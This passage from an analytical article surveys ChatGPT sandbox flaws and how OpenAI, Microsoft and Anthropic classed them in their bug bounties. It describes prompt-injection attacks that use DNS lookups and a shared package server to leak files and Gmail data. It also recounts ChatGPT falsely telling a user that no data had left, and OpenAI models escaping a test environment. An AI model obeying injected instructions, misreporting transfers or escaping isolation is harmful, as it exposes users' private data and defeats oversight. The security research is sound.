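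| Extracting a GPT's instructions | No | Sometimes | Hardly, given OpenAI's advice to builders | Not a vulnerability; warns builders | Prompt extraction, marked "N/A" |
| Downloading a GPT's knowledge files | Yes, the block on direct downloads | Often | Yes for some builders and for publishers | Not a vulnerability; warns builders | Possibly a read violation, if the request counts as a prompt injection |

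OpenAI is right about the first two rows by any of the three criteria. It also has a good case on instructions, since a model has to read them to follow them and may repeat what it reads. Its position is weakest on the knowledge files. A warning can shift responsibility to builders, but OpenAI would have to explain why it had tried to block the downloads if it called them intended behaviour.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

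OpenAI has since started paying for reports of some problems it does not define as vulnerabilities. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Safety Bug Bounty for risks of abuse and harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". In 2023, it had said that safety issues did not fit well within a bug bounty.

The programme mainly covers agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, such as OpenAI's browser. Prompt injection in the usual sense qualifies if it makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the victim's data, and if it works at least half the time. OpenAI will also pay for flaws that expose its proprietary information. It still excludes jailbreaks, although it sometimes runs private programmes for particular types of jailbreak. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and have "discrete remediation steps", so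 some of the reasoning from 2023 still applies.

The safety programme's top reward is $7,500, for reports of reproducible, high-severity problems that include clear suggested fixes, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The older security programme now pays up to $100,000, but its average reward over the previous three months was $590.95, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The safety programme rewarded two reports in its first few days, at an average of $500.

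Most of what Figueroa found probably wouldn't qualify under the new programme either. There was no attacker or victim, and the GPT instructions he extracted belonged to 0DIN, not OpenAI. A malicious GPT that stole its user's files would be much closer to the attacks OpenAI describes, although OpenAI doesn't list custom GPTs among its examples of agents.

Downloading knowledge files might fit better under the security programme. OpenAI directs researchers there if they find a way for users to reach data "beyond authorized permissions". That phrase fairly describes downloading a copy of a builder's file when the user cannot download the original.

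## Later failures of the container's isolation and how they were classed

OpenAI could dismiss Figueroa's findings because nothing a user did in the container was supposed to affect anything outside it. In 2024 the container had few visible connections to the outside. It had more by 26 January 2026, when *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) described a "massive upgrade" for which Willison could find no documentation. The new features worked even in a free account.

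### The new connections

The model could now run Bash commands directly, and JavaScript as well as Python. Willison also got it to run short programs in nine other languages, including Java and C++. None of this changes the isolation much, because Python could already run system commands and a program's permissions don't depend on its language.

File downloads matter more. The container still could not open connections to the internet, but the model now had a tool that fetched a file from a web address and saved it in the container. A stranger's file may contain text that the model takes as instructions. The request can also leak data, because an attacker who runs the website sees the full address that ChatGPT asks for, including anything private the attacker got the model to add to it.

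OpenAI had evidently anticipated this risk. When Willison had ChatGPT make up a web address and try to download from it, the download tool blocked the request because the model had not opened that address earlier in the conversation. A separate browsing tool accepted a short made-up query but blocked a longer one that contained his previous prompts. He thought these restrictions were probably safe, but wondered how well they would hold up against an experienced security researcher.

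The container could also install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers share through public collections. It got them from a server inside OpenAI's network. Willison had ChatGPT print the container's settings, which gave the server's address and showed that it ran Artifactory, JFrog's software for storing and distributing packages.

A package runs someone else's code alongside the user's files. A bigger change was that different people's containers now had access to the same machine. Two containers that cannot contact each other directly can still communicate if both can leave messages on a third machine.

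### Name lookups as a way out

Another connection, to DNS, is easy to overlook because almost every networked computer has it. DNS is the internet's directory, which translates names such as "example.com" into the numerical addresses that computers use. A program sends the name to a nearby server called a resolver, which forwards the query until it reaches the server responsible for that name. Anyone who owns a domain can run the server responsible for it and record every name that people look up under that domain.

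A lookup can therefore carry data out of the container. A program inside encodes the data in a name under the attacker's domain and requests its address, and the lookup delivers that name to the attacker. The reply can carry data back. Blocking the container's ordinary connections doesn't prevent this, because the resolver contacts the outside world on the container's behalf.

The independent researcher Kai Aizen says that OpenAI dismissed a report about DNS leaks in January 2025. *Dual Critical Failures* (Aizen, 2025) describes an attack that starts with a booby-trapped data file, which runs code in the container when Python loads it. The code prints stolen data as made-up internet names. ChatGPT shows these names in Canvas, its panel for editing text and code, and the user's browser looks them up. In this version the browser makes the lookups, so the container's own network block would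 not have failed even if the attack worked as described.

The evidence is also weak. Aizen shows that the file ran code, but the container is meant to run code. This would matter if a stranger had supplied the file, because the stranger's code would then run among the user's files. The published log of lookups records queries from the same computer that ran the name server, and the data in the first query decodes to "abcdefg". The log shows that the receiving end worked in a laboratory, not that ChatGPT leaked anything. The dates are also inconsistent, since a paper dated February 2025 includes evidence dated October 2025.

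Aizen wrote "Silent Patch" beside OpenAI's dismissal in the timeline, but included no tests from before and after a patch. Aizen is the only source for both the report and OpenAI's response. Aizen complains that Meta took only 11 days to fix the same type of flaw in its Llama Stack software. That comparison is unfair to OpenAI, because outsiders were not meant to run code on a Llama Stack server.

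Aizen tried several known methods of gaining administrator rights and one of escaping through Kubernetes, and all of them failed. The case therefore does not confirm Figueroa's prediction that someone would find an unknown flaw and break out of the sandbox. Nothing in the paper connects the case to Figueroa's work.

### A patient's data

The security company Check Point later demonstrated a DNS leak from the container itself. In its report of 30 March 2026, it confirmed that ordinary outbound connections failed, as OpenAI had promised, but found that DNS lookups still worked.

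The attack began with a malicious prompt, which a victim might copy from a website that offered it as a productivity tip or a way to unlock paid features. Every later message in the conversation could then leak. The attacker could ask for the user's messages, text from uploaded files, or the model's conclusions, which might be more valuable than the source documents.

A custom GPT made the attack easier, because its builder could put the malicious prompt in the instructions and the victim only had to use the GPT. Check Point Research built one that acted as a personal doctor. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results with the patient's name on it, described some symptoms and received an assessment. The name and the assessment also went to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not.

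Before a GPT sends data through an Action, the user normally sees what will be sent and where, and has to approve it. No approval request appeared here. According to the researchers, the model operated as if the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that needed approval.

The channel worked in both directions, so the researchers could also send commands to the container and receive the results without going through the conversation. The model's safety checks did not apply to these commands. In this case an attacker, not the user, was running code in the container that held the victim's files.

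The demonstration would still not count as a sandbox escape under OpenAI's bounty rule, because all the code ran inside the sandbox. OpenAI nevertheless fixed the problem and finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. It told Check Point Research that it had already identified the underlying fault itself. The researchers do not report a severity rating or a reward.

This partly confirms Figueroa's prediction. The isolation did have a serious flaw, but the attackers never left the sandbox. If OpenAI had already found the flaw, it was also not strictly a zero-day when it was reported. There is no sign that the 2024 disclosures helped Check Point find it. Check Point's report does not mention Figueroa or 0DIN, and name lookups are an obvious thing to test on a machine without internet access.

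The channel may not have existed in 2024. The Incoherency blogger's lookups failed that June, which suggests that OpenAI may have opened it later. This isn't conclusive, because a query can reach the outside even when no useful answer comes back.

### The shared clipboard

On 8 September 2026 Check Point Research published Alexey Bukhteyev's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which describes how the containers of different ChatGPT accounts could communicate through the package server.

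Artifactory lets users attach small pieces of descriptive data, called properties, to the packages it stores. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that any container could write these properties and any other container could read them. Bukhteyev's team wrote a property from one account and read it from another moments later. They split data that was too large for one property across several and reassembled it at the other end.

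The channel alone did not give an attacker access to anyone's data. The attacker also had to get an instruction into the victim's conversation so that the victim's ChatGPT would use the channel. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this: a prompt that the victim pastes in, a shared conversation that the victim continues, or a custom GPT.

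The instruction was for ChatGPT to check the package server for a task. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it but also collected the task, carried it out with the victim's permissions and left the result on the server for the attacker. In the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved data from the victim's connected Gmail account. The attacker did not need the victim's password or a server of their own. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only clue was a label that appeared beside the answer after the data had been read.

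The damage depended on what the victim had connected to ChatGPT. A user with no connected apps could lose the conversation and its files, while a user with connected apps might lose email or documents from work. eSecurity Planet recommends the "Always ask" setting, which makes ChatGPT get approval before a connected app does anything. It also quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". If that is right, some malicious instructions will always reach the model, and the container's isolation has to limit what they can do.

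OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the Artifactory server out of service, which closed the path the researchers had used. The channel was already gone by the time they finished their report. Removing the server does not show whether ChatGPT's containers share anything else. According to TechRadar, the researchers also warned that other companies' assistants may have the same weakness.

Of the findings about ChatGPT's container, this one is closest to what Figueroa predicted. One account's container could pass commands to another's, and the attacker could get private data back. But the attack used a service that OpenAI had deliberately connected to the containers, and it did not break through gVisor or reach the host machine.

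The finding also gives some support to Figueroa's argument that what the container reveals can help an attacker. Anyone who printed the settings could learn that the package server existed, and Willison had published its address more than seven months earlier. But there is no evidence that Bukhteyev relied on that post or on anything from 2024. The finding doesn't support Figueroa's claim about opening a file from a second account, because he described sharing a conversation, not using a package server.

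OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment for internal security tests and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows that isolation can fail at OpenAI, as Figueroa expected, but it happened in research infrastructure, not ChatGPT's code container. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, and nothing connects it to the 2024 disclosures.

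medianet reports Check Point's claim that it had demonstrated the package server's weakness before that incident, and that both cases go back to the same shared internal service. If so, OpenAI may have retired the server because of the incident rather than Bukhteyev's report.

### Flaws in the web page preview

Two other findings from late 2026 look similar but involve a different sandbox. ChatGPT can preview a web page it has written, and the preview runs in the user's browser or desktop app, not in the code container. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how Check Point used the preview to get around Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI introduced in June 2026 to make data theft harder. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

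In the other case, the company Parameter Labs found that a shared ChatGPT link could let an attacker act through the account of a person who opened it. Figueroa had also worried about shared conversations, but this flaw endangered the recipient rather than the sender. We can't infer anything about the code container from either preview flaw.

### How Microsoft and Anthropic classed similar reports

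Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant a Python sandbox in April 2025, which the security company Eye Security found quite similar to ChatGPT's. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) explains how the team gained root (administrator) access inside it. A script that ran as root relied on a tool that an ordinary user could replace. Bernard writes that this got them "Absolutely nothing!" The team found no files in the administrator's folder and no interesting logs, and Microsoft had patched every known way of breaking out of the sandbox.

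Microsoft still treated this as a vulnerability. Eye Security reported it on 18 April 2025, and on 25 July Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and closed the case as moderate. Moderate flaws don't earn a bounty, so the team received only an acknowledgement. It is less clear how the flaw would be classed under OpenAI's rule, because the code never left the sandbox, but the account name, one of OpenAI's signs that code is still inside, would have changed.

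A year later, researchers did escape from Copilot's sandbox. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes how they reached the host machine and found a path from there to the victim's Microsoft 365 data. The flaw is rated high severity, at 8.8 out of 10. The researchers also became root inside the sandbox along the way, but agreed with Bernard that this has little impact by itself.

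Judging by these two cases, root access inside the sandbox is a minor flaw and an escape is a serious one. The ChatMate escape is the kind of break Figueroa predicted for ChatGPT, though it happened in another company's product. The researchers began by mapping the sandbox from the inside, which supports his view that such exploration can lead to something worse.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave Rehberger two different answers in 2025. In May he reported that Claude Code, its programming agent, could leak data through DNS lookups if it read a file containing malicious instructions. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Anthropic quickly rated this as high severity, at 7.1 out of 10, and reported a fix on 6 June. Aizen's report to OpenAI relied on the same principle but was reportedly unsuccessful. The difference may be partly due to the evidence, since Rehberger had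 demonstrated the leak in the product itself.

Rehberger next reported that malicious instructions could make Claude collect a user's saved chat data and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Like Bukhteyev's attack, this used the company's own service to move the data. He filed the report on 25 October, and Anthropic closed it an hour later as out of scope, explaining that the problem was a model safety issue. Rehberger objected in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that it was a security vulnerability.

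After he published, Anthropic accepted the finding as a valid security issue on 30 October and blamed a "process hiccup" for its earlier decision, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*.

As SecurityWeek notes, Anthropic's documentation had warned that Claude's network access could lead to leaks. It advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. In the end, the report was in scope despite this warning. OpenAI, by contrast, pointed to its own warning to builders when it denied that downloading their knowledge files was a vulnerability.
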